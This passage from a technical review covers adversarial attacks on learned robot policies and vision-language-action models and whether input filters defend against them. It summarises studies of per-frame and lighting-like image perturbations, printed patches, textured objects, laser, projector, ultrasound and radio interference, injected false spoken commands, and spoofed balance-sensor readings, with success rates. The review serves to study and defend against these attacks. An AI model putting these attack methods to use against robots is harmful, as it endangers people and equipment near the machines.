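| Lighting-like change | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Jin and colleagues ran 620 physical trials in total and report that attacks reduced success by an average of 61%. Their results show that this is a drop of 61 percentage points, from about 72% to 11%, or a relative drop of roughly 85%.

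The per-frame attack is the most demanding because the attacker must see each image, compute a pattern for it and insert it before the policy acts. This took about 0.1 seconds per image for ACT but 3 seconds for π0 and about 5 for the diffusion policy, far too slow for smooth video. In an informal test, nine lab members who had not worked on the project watched recordings and pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. They took 1.8 seconds on average to notice the per-frame attack, which visibly slowed the video, and 6.3 seconds to notice the fixed pattern. In both cases, the gripper was about 12 millimetres off course when they noticed.

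A fixed pattern avoids the delay because the attacker computes it in advance, but it cannot adapt to images that differ from the training data. It did less damage than the per-frame attack. A pattern computed on ACT also did little harm to π0 on the same task, which is consistent with the uneven transfer that Kalra and colleagues found in simulation.

The attacks were much better at making the task fail than at controlling the robot. In a second set of trials, the attacker tried to push one wrist joint in a chosen direction. The fixed and per-frame patterns moved the joint by about 1% of its normal action or less, sometimes in the wrong direction, yet the task usually still failed. The lighting-like attack shifted the joint by an average of 2% to 5% per step in debridement and less than 1% in suturing, where the tissue resists the needle. Shifts this small matter only because they can accumulate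 over many steps of the control loop.

### Printed patches

An attacker using a printed patch needs access to the scene but not to the computer. Designing the patch usually still requires the weights of the policy or its encoder, but the attacker can do this long before going near the robot. The *TAPDreamer* trials on a physical arm showed that the attack can work outside simulation.

The *TAPDreamer* tests also showed that the patch is sensitive to position, which limits this threat. A camera on the robot's wrist makes the attack harder still, because the patch shrinks, tilts and leaves the view as the arm moves. An attacker can also choose when a patch appears or design it to work when only part of it is visible, which matters mainly for temporal filters.

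In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured how the viewing angle affects an attack's success. Their simulated gripper carried a wrist camera and used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to approach a soup can. They compared a flat patch with a textured three-dimensional object, both optimised under the same conditions with full access to the policy. When viewed nearly face-on, the patch made the robot miss the can in 77% of runs, and the object did so in 79%. At angles of 70 to 90 degrees, the robot failed in 44% of runs with the patch and 57% with the object. The gap at these angles was wider when the attack aimed to draw the gripper to the patch or object instead, which succeeded in 11% of runs with the patch and 34% with the object.

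### Textured objects

An attacker does not have to place a three-dimensional object as carefully as a flat one, because it can be seen from many directions. In Lee and colleagues' main simulations, a bottle with an optimised texture made the robot miss the can in 82% of runs, averaged over starting distances from 25 to 80 centimetres. Every run began from a position where the policy could succeed without the attack.

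The failure rate depended heavily on the attacker's aim. When Lee and colleagues optimised the texture only to disrupt the policy's actions, the robot failed in 15% of runs. The robot would turn away, the bottle would leave the picture, and the policy would recover. A texture that attracts the gripper stays in view and continues to mislead the policy. In a closed loop, the texture that causes the largest error at one moment may not cause the most failures over a whole run.

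The attack assumes full access to one policy, but it also worked on others. A texture made for a policy with the image network ResNet-18 caused failure in 81% of runs on that policy and in 70% to 78% of runs on policies with three other image networks. The attack transferred more broadly than Kalra and colleagues found between cloned policies, perhaps because an attacker can vary a conspicuous object far more than a faint pattern. The task also makes the attack easier, since all these policies have to approach one object and ignore another.

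In physical tests, Lee and colleagues put printed textures on a cube and a cylinder and placed them in front of a Fetch robot in two settings, with 30 trials for each combination of object and setting. The robot missed its target in 60% to 77% of trials, compared with 81% to 85% in simulation. When other objects hid 40% to 70% of the textured object, the robot missed in 50% to 57% of trials. Some of these misses may be ordinary failures, and there is no published failure rate for the physical robot with an untreated cube or cylinder to compare them with.

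In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked two larger policies, π0 and RDT (a diffusion-based VLA for two-armed robots), using a textured sphere with a radius of three centimetres. They call the attack black-box because it uses only the policies' outputs, not their gradients. However, the attacker must be able to run the policy repeatedly in a simulator, and the optimisation took about a week on one data-centre processor. This is realistic for an openly released model but would be harder with a hosted service that limits or monitors queries.

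One sphere design was tested on 13 simulated tasks, each in an easy version with a clean desk and a hard version with random lighting, materials and irrelevant objects. The table gives average success over the tasks.

| Policy and setting | Without sphere | With sphere | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, easy | 60% | 27% | 32.3 |
| RDT, hard | 33% | 2% | 31.2 |
| π0, easy | 77% | 37% | 39.9 |
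| π0, hard | 36% | 2% | 33.8 |

Although the drops are similar, the sphere prevented about half of the successes in the easy version and nearly all of them in the hard version. The policies already performed poorly in the hard version because of the clutter.

Yang and colleagues report no trials with a plain sphere, so some of the drop in success could come from having any unfamiliar ball on the desk. Their other results suggest that this effect is small. A sphere optimised only to cause jerky movement, one of the attack's several aims, lowered success by 8 to 12 points. A plain sphere would probably do no more harm than that, so at least 20 points of the drop caused by the fully optimised sphere would be due to its optimisation.

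On a physical two-armed robot, average success over five tasks fell from 43% to 18% for RDT and from 60% to 28% for π0. Yang and colleagues also report that 81.4% and 82.2% of the effect seen in simulation remained on the real robot, but they don't say how many physical trials these figures are based on.

### Lighting

Changes in lighting make good cover for an attack because they appear in camera images all day. The third telesurgery attack imitates changes in brightness, contrast or gamma, the curve that relates light intensity to pixel value. A small network trained in advance computes the change for each incoming image in 4 to 20 milliseconds, depending on the policy. Jin and colleagues altered the images digitally and did not change the physical lighting. The attacker still needs the policy's weights, its training data and access to the video stream.

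Unlike the other pixel attacks, this attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change the image. Training only encourages the alteration to look like a plausible lighting change. As a result, it changed the images more than the other attacks did in most tests, but observers still took 5.2 seconds on average to notice that something was wrong. By then the gripper was 43 millimetres off course, more than three times as far as with the other two attacks.

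This kind of change matters for filters because blurring does not remove it. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the weights add up to one. If $x$ is the clean image, $B$ the blur, and a lighting change multiplies every value by $k$ and adds $q$, then

$$B(kx+q) = k\,B(x) + q .$$

The policy receives a blurred image with exactly the same lighting change. Something similar holds when the change is not uniform but varies slowly across the image. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $s$ pixels multiplies the strength of a ripple with wavelength $\lambda$ by

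$$e^{-2\pi^2 s^2/\lambda^2}.$$

A blur with $s=2$ leaves less than 1% of a ripple that repeats every 4 pixels, but 99.8% of one that spans a 224-pixel image. A stronger blur would erase the needle long before it erased the false lighting. Averaging successive images would probably not help much either, because the altered images were nearly as consistent between frames as those with a fixed pattern.

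The telesurgery study tested JPEG compression, which discards fine detail as a blur does, on ACT's debridement task. It did not test a blur. With compression, successes in ten trials rose from 6 to 8 under the fixed pattern and from 0 to 3 under the per-frame pattern, but stayed at 0 under the lighting-like attack. Jin and colleagues interpret the rise from 6 to 8 as almost complete protection, but with only ten trials each, that difference could easily be due to chance. The clearest result is that compression did not help against the lighting-like attack.

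That result fits the argument about slow variation but does not prove it. A uniform change in brightness and contrast has only two adjustable numbers per colour, while the attacking network can adjust every pixel. Some of the harm may come from detail that real lighting would not produce, and the attack may have survived compression because it was larger. The study also did not test random lighting changes of the same strength, so we cannot tell how much of the harm comes from optimising the change and how much from the policies coping badly with any unfamiliar light.

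### Light, sound and radio waves aimed at the hardware

An attacker can also interfere with the sensor itself, without changing the scene or the software. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested six such attacks on cameras and two on microphones. One laser attack floods the camera with light and another produces coloured stripes. A projector adds false images. Electromagnetic interference disturbs the cable that carries the picture, causing purple stripes or a picture stitched together from parts of different frames. In cameras with image stabilisation, ultrasound can shake the motion sensor, and the camera then blurs the picture by correcting for movement that never happened.

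Ultrasound or modulated light can also affect a microphone inaudibly, which matters for VLAs that receive spoken instructions through speech recognition. One attack drowns out the user's command, and the other appends a false one.

The assumed attacker does not know the policy, its training data or the exact type of sensor. The attacker needs specialised equipment close to the robot and can switch the interference on and off at will. Lu and colleagues chose the attack strength by searching in simulation on the same four VLAs they later attacked, so the attacker in the experiment knew somewhat more than the threat model implies.

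For the physical tests, the researchers fine-tuned each VLA on an hour of demonstrations in which a person steered a Franka arm to pick up and place a block. The arm had an overview camera, a wrist camera and a microphone. The table shows the number of successes in ten trials. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
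| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light projection | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Purple stripes (interference) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Stitched picture (interference) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coloured stripes (laser) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Command drowned out | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| False command added | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Across all camera attacks, the robots succeeded in 12 of 240 trials, and 11 of those successes were with π0. The consequences included dropped objects, collisions, grasping the wrong object and erratic movement.

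Lu and colleagues see strong agreement between these results and their simulations, but the results for π0 and π0-FAST hardly support that. In simulation, π0 still completed about 91% of tasks under the strongest light projection and 76% with the most severely stitched images. On the physical robot, it succeeded once in ten attempts under light projection and never with stitched images. The real interference may have been stronger than the simulated version, or training on an hour of demonstrations of one task may have produced a more fragile policy. In either case, the simulations overestimated how well the more robust models would withstand interference on the physical robot.

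Blurring images as a defence could itself disable some policies. In the simulations, the weakest ultrasound blur cut OpenVLA's average success from about 77% to 5%, while OpenVLA-OFT lost less than two points. This blur came from false camera motion and may have been stronger than a typical filter's, but the result shows that loss of detail alone can disable one policy and barely affect a closely related one.

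The effect of the microphone attacks depended on whether the policy needed the instruction. When the instruction was missing in simulation, all four VLAs did worst on the tasks that use the same scene for different goals, with average success of 10% or less. In other task groups, each scene had only one matching instruction, and some policies apparently inferred the task from the image. The false command to stay still and ignore the user's instruction stopped OpenVLA-OFT almost completely, apparently because that model follows language more closely, including an attacker's.

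To defend the models, Lu and colleagues retrained them on data in which 30% of the examples contained simulated camera attacks. This lowered success without an attack by about three percentage points for OpenVLA and by less, on average, for the other models. Under medium ultrasound blur, retraining raised OpenVLA's average success rate from almost zero to 44% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 68% to 97%. Under light projection, it raised OpenVLA's success rate only from 42% to 45%.

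All these tests were simulated, used medium attack strength, repeated the types of attack seen in training and left out the microphone attacks. It is therefore unclear whether the defence would work on the physical robot or against a new kind of interference. The training also used ready-made distortions instead of searching for the worst pattern against each model, which may explain why it reduced performance on clean inputs so little. In the telesurgery study, adversarial training recomputed worst-case perturbations throughout. It reduced ACT's successes on clean images from nine in ten to three in ten, and the policy still failed every trial under the lighting-like attack.

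### Balance sensors and lidar

Legged robots depend heavily on readings other than images, such as body tilt, which they estimate with an inertial sensor. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second network, the adversary, to make a four-legged ANYmal robot fall. In their best-known result, the adversary pushed the robot in simulation and did not alter its sensor readings. A simple walking policy survived 1,000 trials of four standard push tests without a fall, but the adversary made it fall every time with forces under the same limit of 100 newtons per axis. Random tests missed the worst case here too. A hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each spent five minutes trying to make the robot fall by joystick, and three succeeded.

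The sensor experiment used a stronger policy, from the winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves. The adversary made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, in simulation and in reality, by falsifying its estimated orientation by up to three degrees and choosing its walking commands, up to 0.5 metres per second. The same attack failed when orientation errors were limited to two degrees. Orientation errors of up to three degrees did not cause a fall on their own, and neither did commands or weak forces on the feet, but any two of the three together did.

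Motion-capture measurements showed natural orientation errors of almost three degrees while the robot walked on a flat indoor floor, so the errors the adversary introduced were no larger than natural ones. However, the adversary chose each error knowing the robot's current state, and the experiment does not show how often such a sequence would occur by chance. Shi and colleagues use the adversary mainly to find weaknesses before deployment. Giving it access to the robot's internal readings is reasonable for that purpose, but an outsider would find that access hard to obtain.

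These errors are also hard to filter out. The adversary could change the orientation error by at most 0.3 degrees every 0.02 seconds, so a full swing from −3 to +3 degrees and back takes at least 0.8 seconds. Averaging the readings over 0.1 seconds would leave about 97% of such a swing. A much longer average would reduce it more, but would also delay the detection of a real fall. Retraining worked better in this case. After Shi and colleagues exposed the policy to the adversary in 5% of its training runs, a newly trained adversary could not make it fall with errors of up to five degrees, and walking accuracy hardly changed.

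The later evidence on such sensors is thinner than the evidence on cameras. In their survey of robots built on foundation models, Liu and colleagues found that 29 of 58 attack studies up to August 2026 involved raw perception or sensor data. Only four directly targeted the robot's stored state, such as its position or joint angles. One attack they describe, RIPA, uses lidar and state data, along with speech and text in images, to inject instructions into the robot's language model, which is a different problem from a lidar reporting slightly wrong distances. The ultrasound attack in *Phantom Menace* does disturb an inertial sensor, but it affects the policy only by blurring the picture.

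### Limits of the evidence

Most tests of these attacks are digital. Liu and colleagues consider physical validation the weaker part of research on perception attacks, since a real attack has to survive changes in angle, distance, light and the camera's automatic exposure. Digital tests can overstate or understate the danger. The textured objects lost some of their effect in the physical world, whereas the hardware attacks on π0 did far more damage there than in simulation.

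Many attacks also require open model weights. The telesurgery attacks and the textured bottle need them, and the sphere needs a copy of the policy that the attacker can run freely. Jin and colleagues, like Patil and colleagues, justify this assumption by pointing to the growing number of openly released policies, but it is less realistic for a robot with private fine-tuning or a hosted model. In principle, only the hardware attacks need no model at all, and several of them work by destroying the image. Blinding the camera would defeat almost any vision system, so those results reveal little about weaknesses specific to learned policies.

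The physical tests are also small, with ten trials per condition in both the telesurgery study and *Phantom Menace*. A policy that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten trials in about 6% of such tests, so a zero success rate in their tables is strong evidence of serious damage but not proof that the policy can never succeed. None of the four camera studies includes π0.5 or any newer model, so their success rates cannot be applied to the robots that companies are now preparing to sell.

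## What does a filter do to the signal and to the control loop?

A filter changes every reading, including the correct ones. It protects a policy only if it weakens perturbations more than the information the task requires. Spatial filters work within one image, while temporal filters combine successive readings and so also delay the policy's response to any change in the scene.

### Filters within one image

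Gaussian blur is a weighted average in which the nearest pixels count most. As the earlier calculation for false lighting showed, it nearly erases fine ripples but leaves slow changes in brightness intact. It also softens edges. A blur with a standard deviation of two pixels leaves a line one pixel wide with only about a fifth of its contrast, which may be too little for a policy that has to locate a needle.

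How much blur lowers a policy's success rate depends on the task. *StableVLA* (2026) reports one policy's success rates on blurred images from the LIBERO benchmark. At the third severity level of Gaussian blur, success fell from 72.2% to 38.6% on the tasks that test spatial relations, but only from 96.0% to 93.0% on the tasks that vary the object. At the fifth level, it fell to zero on the spatial tasks and 20.2% on the object tasks.

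A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small window around it, such as the fifth of the nine sorted values in a 3 by 3 window. It removes an isolated black or white speck, which is never the middle value, and keeps a straight boundary between two large areas sharp. It can also delete thin objects, such as a thread one pixel wide, which fills only three of the nine pixels. Some very fine perturbations pass through unchanged, such as a checkerboard of single pixels, where five of the nine values match the centre.

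The table shows how much of three faint patterns on a plain background remains after filtering. The mean filter takes a simple average over the same 3 by 3 window.

| Filter | Single-pixel checkerboard | One-pixel line | Uniform change in brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, standard deviation 2 | almost none | 20% | 100% |
| 3 by 3 mean | 11% | 33% | 100% |
| 3 by 3 median | 100% | 0% | 100% |

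Reducing the bit depth rounds each colour value to a coarser scale. For a value $v$ between 0 and 1 and a depth of $i$ bits, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compute

$$v' = \frac{\operatorname{round}\big(v\,(2^i-1)\big)}{2^i-1}.$$

Rounding an ordinary image to four bits reduces its 256 levels to 16, spaced 17 levels apart. A perturbation that raises a value from 100 to 108 disappears, because both round to 102. One that raises a value from 110 to 118 grows from 8 levels to 17, because 110 rounds to 102 and 118 to 119. If the clean values are evenly spread, a rise of 8 levels pushes 8 out of every 17 values over a threshold, and each of those jumps by 17, so the average rise is still 8. Rounding therefore erases many individual changes but does not weaken a consistent one on average. It also removes faint differences in shade that the task may need, such as the outline of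 a white cup on a white table.

Xu, Evans and Qi did not propose using such a filter alone as a defence. They point out that if the filter reduces images to one bit per pixel, an attacker could set every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51. The image would look uniformly grey to a person, but the filter would turn it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

JPEG compression rounds more selectively. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) describes how the algorithm separates brightness from colour, stores the colour at lower resolution, and expresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns. The algorithm then rounds the strength of each pattern, using larger steps for finer patterns. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the step is 16 for the block's average and 99 for the finest pattern. A uniform rise of 8 levels has a strength of 64, exactly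 four steps, so it passes unchanged. The finest pattern with a peak of 8 levels has a strength of about 33, less than half a step, so rounding removes it if the clean block contains nothing similar.

JPEG was designed around human vision, so it may discard information that a robot needs. In *Learned Image Compression for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose methods spend most of their data on visually complex regions, whether or not these matter to the task. A patterned tablecloth may take up more data than the plain handle the robot has to grasp. Kim and colleagues instead trained a compressor on the policy's action error. In one comparison, with 63.5% of the entries in the compressed code kept, the policy succeeded in 61.3% of runs when the compressor selected the entries and 0.8% when they were selected at random. This gap overstates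 the benefit of learned selection, because the decoder had been trained with it and not with random selection. However, it does show that the amount of data a filter keeps is a poor guide to how much the filter harms the policy's performance.

Tests on image classifiers give a rough idea of how much filters reduce accuracy on clean images. In Xu, Evans and Qi's tests on ImageNet photographs, a small classifier was correct on 69.7% of unfiltered images. Accuracy was 68.0% with four-bit colour, 65.4% with a 2 by 2 median filter and 62.1% with a 3 by 3 median filter. Das and colleagues dropped seven-pixel median windows from the *SHIELD* experiments because accuracy was extremely poor. A robot may need more precision than a classifier. If a filter moves the edge of a cup by two pixels, "cup" is still the right label, but the robot's grasp may fail.

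### What a known filter leaves to the attacker

A filter that takes weighted averages is a matrix $K$ that turns the image $x$ into $Kx$. If a linear policy has weights $w$, a perturbation $\eta$ changes its output by

$$w\cdot(K\eta) = (K^{\top}w)\cdot\eta ,$$

where $K^{\top}$ is $K$ with rows and columns swapped. To the attacker, the filter and the policy together are just another linear policy with weights $K^{\top}w$. Matching the signs of these weights under an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ changes the output by

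$$\varepsilon \sum_i \big|(K^{\top}w)_i\big| .$$

Take an image of four pixels in a ring, so that the last one borders the first, and a filter that averages each pixel with its two neighbours:

$$K=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&1\\1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&1\\1&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The filter turns the alternating perturbation $(\varepsilon,-\varepsilon,\varepsilon,-\varepsilon)$ into $(-\varepsilon/3,\varepsilon/3,-\varepsilon/3,\varepsilon/3)$, cutting its size to a third and reversing its signs. A constant perturbation passes through unchanged. The worst-case change in the policy's output falls from $4\varepsilon$ to $4\varepsilon/3$ for weights $(1,-1,1,-1)$ but stays at $4\varepsilon$ for weights $(1,1,1,1)$. The filter therefore helps only when the policy is sensitive to differences between neighboring input values.

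Even then, the filter may not help the robot. If the task requires the policy to recognise an alternating texture, the filter also cuts the response to the real texture to a third, so the attack is as large relative to the signal as before. The filter is useful when a policy reacts to fine detail it does not need. Suppose the correct action depends only on overall brightness, but training produced the weights $(3,-1,3,-1)$. With the filter, the effective weights are $(1/3,5/3,1/3,5/3)$. The response to overall brightness stays the same, while the worst case falls from $8\varepsilon$ to $4\varepsilon$.

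The attacker has to change the pattern to reach that new worst case. With the filter, the old alternating pattern changes the output by only $8\varepsilon/3$, but a uniform change in brightness changes it by the full $4\varepsilon$. A test that reused the old pattern would therefore suggest that the filter cuts the worst-case change in the output by two thirds, when it cuts it by half.

Most measurements of which frequencies networks are sensitive to come from classifiers. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that normally trained classifiers are highly sensitive to added patterns at all but the lowest frequencies, so a blur can remove many of the patterns that affect them. Classifiers trained with random noise or adversarial examples were much less sensitive to high-frequency patterns but more sensitive to those at the lowest frequencies. A blur would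 presumably add less protection to a policy trained that way.

How a perturbation looks is a poor guide to how much of it a blur will remove. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a 2017 contest, notes that adversarial patterns look like fine noise to people, but blurring them often reveals a substantial low-frequency component. The report suggests that human vision notices the fine part more.

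### Averages over time

A moving average outputs the mean of the last $N$ readings. An exponential average stores one running value $y$ and moves it part of the way towards each new reading $x_t$:

$$y_t = (1-\alpha)\,y_{t-1} + \alpha\,x_t .$$

Suppose the filter gives each new reading a weight $\alpha$ of 0.2. If a perturbation alternates between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ from one reading to the next, the running value settles into an alternation of size $h$, where $h=-0.8h+0.2\varepsilon$. So $h$ is $\varepsilon/9$, or 11% of the original. The filter reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to a third of its original value. A constant error, such as a universal pattern, passes through in full.

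For slow signals, the exponential average adds a delay of $(1-\alpha)/\alpha = 4$ readings, or about 200 milliseconds. If an object crosses the table at ten centimetres a second, the filtered reading puts it two centimetres behind its true position. Switching to a moving average doesn't help. Its delay is $(N-1)/2$ readings, so with $N=9$ it has the same delay as the exponential average, and it reduces alternation and noise by the same amount.

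Averaging also flattens sudden events. If a touch sensor registers contact for a single reading, the exponential average reduces the spike to 20% of its height, which then fades. Averaging whole images turns a moving gripper into a trail of faint copies.

In *ZAPS-DA*, Shamass (2026) separated this loss from the effect of delay. He trained simulated driving policies to imitate smoothed versions of another policy's actions. Each action was smoothed together with those before and after it, using a centred window that caused no systematic delay. When he widened the window for throttle and braking from 7 to 17 actions, the crash rate rose from 15% to 39%. He attributes this to the wider window averaging away the sudden braking that the policy needed near other cars. He smoothed actions rather than sensor readings, but a filter on the readings could hide a car braking ahead in the same way.

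A centred window includes readings that come after the one being filtered, so a filter on a running robot has to wait for them. Shamass calculated that an ordinary moving average would need a delay of about 0.84 seconds to make the steering as smooth as his method did. A car at motorway speed travels about 25 metres in that time.

### Why delay can make a robot overshoot

Consider again the arm whose distance from its target is $x_t$ and whose policy removes a fixed fraction $k$ of the distance it perceives. With the exponential average in front of the policy, the loop becomes

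$$y_t = 0.8\,y_{t-1}+0.2\,x_t, \qquad x_{t+1}=a\,x_t-k\,y_t .$$

Let $a=1$ and $k=0.2$, and let the arm start from rest ten centimetres from the target. The table gives the distance to the target in centimetres, which is negative when the arm has gone past it.

| Time | True distance without filter | True distance with filter | Filtered reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.15 s | 5.1 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
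| 0.30 s | 2.6 | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.60 s | 0.7 | −2.5 | −0.4 |
| 1.00 s | 0.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 |

After 0.3 seconds the arm has almost reached its target, but the filtered reading still shows it nearly five centimetres short. The policy therefore keeps moving the arm, which overshoots by two and a half centimetres, whereas without the filter it never overshoots. An overshoot of that size is enough to knock over a cup.

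The swing dies away in this example, but in general that depends on how late the corrections arrive relative to the length of the swing's cycle. This relative delay is called phase lag and is measured in degrees, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. At 5 radians per second, a cycle takes 1.26 seconds. The exponential average delays such a swing by about 144 milliseconds, or 41 degrees, and reduces it to 67% of its original size.

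A timely correction pushes against the error. If the error oscillates and the correction arrives half a cycle late, the error has changed sign, and the correction pushes the robot further in the direction it is already going, like a push timed to the motion of a child's swing. If such a late correction is at least as large as the error that caused it, the oscillation never dies out.

Half a cycle is 180 degrees, and the rest of the loop uses up much of that even without a filter. When a policy commands speed, the position lags the command by 90 degrees because speed takes time to add up to distance. At 5 radians per second, a network that takes 100 milliseconds to compute an action adds about 29 degrees of lag, which leaves 61. The filter's 41 degrees would reduce that reserve to about 20 if corrections act at full strength at this frequency. The true reserve is somewhat larger because the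 filter also weakens the corrections.

A filter leaves less margin for stabilising robots that fall over when left alone ($a>1$). A policy that sees the raw reading can stabilise such a robot with any $k$ between $a-1$ and $a+1$. With the filter, the loop has two linked variables, $x$ and $y$, and the product of the loop's two growth factors is $0.8a$ whatever $k$ is. Once $a$ reaches 1.25, that product is at least 1, so part of the error never fades. No $k$ can then stabilise the robot if the policy reacts only to the latest filtered reading. At $a=1.25$, an uncorrected error grows by 25% per reading and doubles in about 0.16 seconds.

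Studies of current VLAs confirm that delay lowers success rates when objects move, although they delayed whole images or commands and did not test filters. *RAVEL* (2026) paused a simulator during computation so that only the age of the image varied. When the images were eight control steps old instead of two, success on moving-object tasks fell from 46.89% to 31.11%.

In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how long a policy took to compute its actions. With targets moving at ten centimetres a second, 100 milliseconds of computing time cut the success rate on one task from 71.5% to 40.5% and on another from 86.5% to 74.0%. They found that old images did the most harm where the task required precision. Some of the losses came from the robot pausing while it waited for the network, and a filter would not cause those pauses.

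Delay can cause failure even in a still scene, because the robot moves. In a pilot test for *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), executing commands 400 milliseconds late cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. The remedy was to wait until the arm had settled and then plan again from a new image. Waiting would also work for an averaging filter, whose exponential version comes within 10% of a new constant value after 11 readings, or just over half a second. A robot that has to catch something or keep its balance cannot wait that long.

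### Filtered images and a policy trained on raw ones

Even if a filter removes no information the task requires, it can make a policy fail by producing images unlike those the policy was trained on. For example, a policy may have learned to locate a cup by its sharp rim. After a blur, the cup is still easy to find from its colour and shape, but the policy has never had to rely on them.

Retraining the policy on filtered images can distinguish this mismatch from a real loss of information, because any performance that returns was lost to mismatch. In the *Phantom Menace* simulations, retraining restored almost all the success that OpenVLA-OFT had lost to blur, so the blurred images evidently still contained nearly everything the tasks required.

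A policy retrained on filtered inputs works best at the filter settings it was trained on. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, retrained an image classifier at nine levels of JPEG quality. The version trained at quality 20, the strongest compression, did best on images of that quality and worst on images of quality 100, and the version trained at quality 100 did the reverse. A robot whose filter becomes stronger in dim light might therefore need training across the whole range of settings.

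Retraining can also undo the filter's protection. In the four-pixel example, suppose the task depends on the alternating texture, so the policy needs its weights of $(1,-1,1,-1)$. The filter cuts the policy's response to the texture to a third and reverses its sign. Retraining will correct this by multiplying the weights by −3, which restores the response to its original strength but also returns the attacker's worst case to $4\varepsilon$. The only information retraining cannot recover is what the filter deletes outright, for example by rounding. It is therefore unsafe to measure a filter's protection on the original policy and its clean performance on the retrained one.

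### The CAPS argument

The best-known argument against adding filters to learned policies concerns the policies' outputs. Policies trained by reinforcement learning often produce jerky commands, and a filter between the policy and the motors is one way to smooth them. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) explains why such a filter is inadequate and instead proposes CAPS, a training penalty that discourages abrupt changes in the policy's actions.

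A network trained without a filter has learned how the robot responds to its commands, and adding a filter changes that response. Mysore and colleagues demonstrate this on a toy problem in which the policy observes the gap between a current value and a goal, then outputs an amount to add to the current value. When they filtered a trained network's output, the median and exponential filters caused some overshoot and oscillation. A weighted sum of a fixed number of past outputs caused a complete loss of control.

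Much of this would happen to any controller. The ideal policy for the toy problem outputs exactly the gap and reaches the goal in one step. With an exponential average on its output, with weight 0.2 and starting from zero, the same policy overshoots by 48% of the initial gap. Mysore and colleagues had also tuned their filters for a classical controller, not for the network, so we can't tell from their demonstration whether neural networks are especially vulnerable to filtering or the filter was unsuitable. A mild filter may do no harm. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) reports that an exponential average on the actions improved a skid-steer loader's controller, though the controller could also run without it.

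Their other objection is that an output filter can disrupt training. Reinforcement learning normally relies on the Markov assumption that the current state and action are enough to predict what happens next. An output filter breaks this assumption because the motors receive a mixture of the current action and earlier ones, so the same action in the same visible state can have different results. In preliminary tests, policies trained with a filter but without a record of past states could fail to learn at all, and Mysore and colleagues think this is the likely reason.

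Later projects show that such failures can be avoided. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) kept a filter with a 4 Hz cut-off on the policy's output throughout training, and a jumping policy learned less well without it. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) also included a simple output filter in the training environment, partly to protect the laboratory equipment.

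The objection about hidden memory also applies to temporal filters on a policy's inputs. In the table of the overshooting arm, the filtered reading is 4.7 centimetres when the arm is two millimetres from the target. An arm resting 4.7 centimetres from the target would produce the same reading but need a different action. A policy that sees only this reading cannot learn to tell the two cases apart. This is also true of behaviour cloning, even though copying demonstrations does not rely on the Markov assumption. A spatial filter has no memory, so it does not add this ambiguity, although it can still make two different scenes look alike.

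If every part of the control loop is linear and does not change over time, an averaging filter adds the same lag whether it comes before or after the policy. Real policies are not linear, so the filter's position matters. An output filter limits how abruptly the motors move, whatever the policy does, and does not alter the images themselves. An input filter gives the policy unfamiliar images and cannot stop it from producing a jerky action.

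The natural reply is to train the policy with the filter in place and give it a history of readings. For the exponential average, two filtered readings are enough to recover the raw one:

$$x_t = 5\,y_t - 4\,y_{t-1}.$$

Giving the policy a history of inputs removes the ambiguity and lets it learn to compensate for the lag. Mysore and colleagues had some success with this approach on simple tasks, but it failed on their drone, and they suspect that the drone's more complicated dynamics were the cause. For images, a history also makes the input much larger. Nine RGB frames of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 1.35 million values.

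A policy that uses the formula to recover the raw reading also recovers the attacker's alternating perturbation at full strength, although the filter had cut it to 11%. Training on clean data gives the policy no reason to avoid this, because the raw reading is the most up-to-date information it can get. Training with realistic noise does, because the policy then has to balance fresh readings against smooth ones, in effect learning its own filter.

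## Do filters help against ordinary sensor noise?

Filters help against ordinary sensor noise when the errors are independent from reading to reading and average to zero. The best evidence comes from policies whose inputs are short lists of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, rather than images. Most everyday changes that make VLAs fail, such as a moved camera, do not average out, so smoothing cannot reverse them.

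### When averaging works

Suppose a distance sensor has independent random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 6 millimetres. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of $n$ errors has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the average divides its variance by $n^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Averaging $n$ readings with independent noise reduces the standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. With nine readings, it falls from 6 millimetres to 2. Reducing it to 1 millimetre takes 36 readings, or 1.8 seconds at 20 readings per second.

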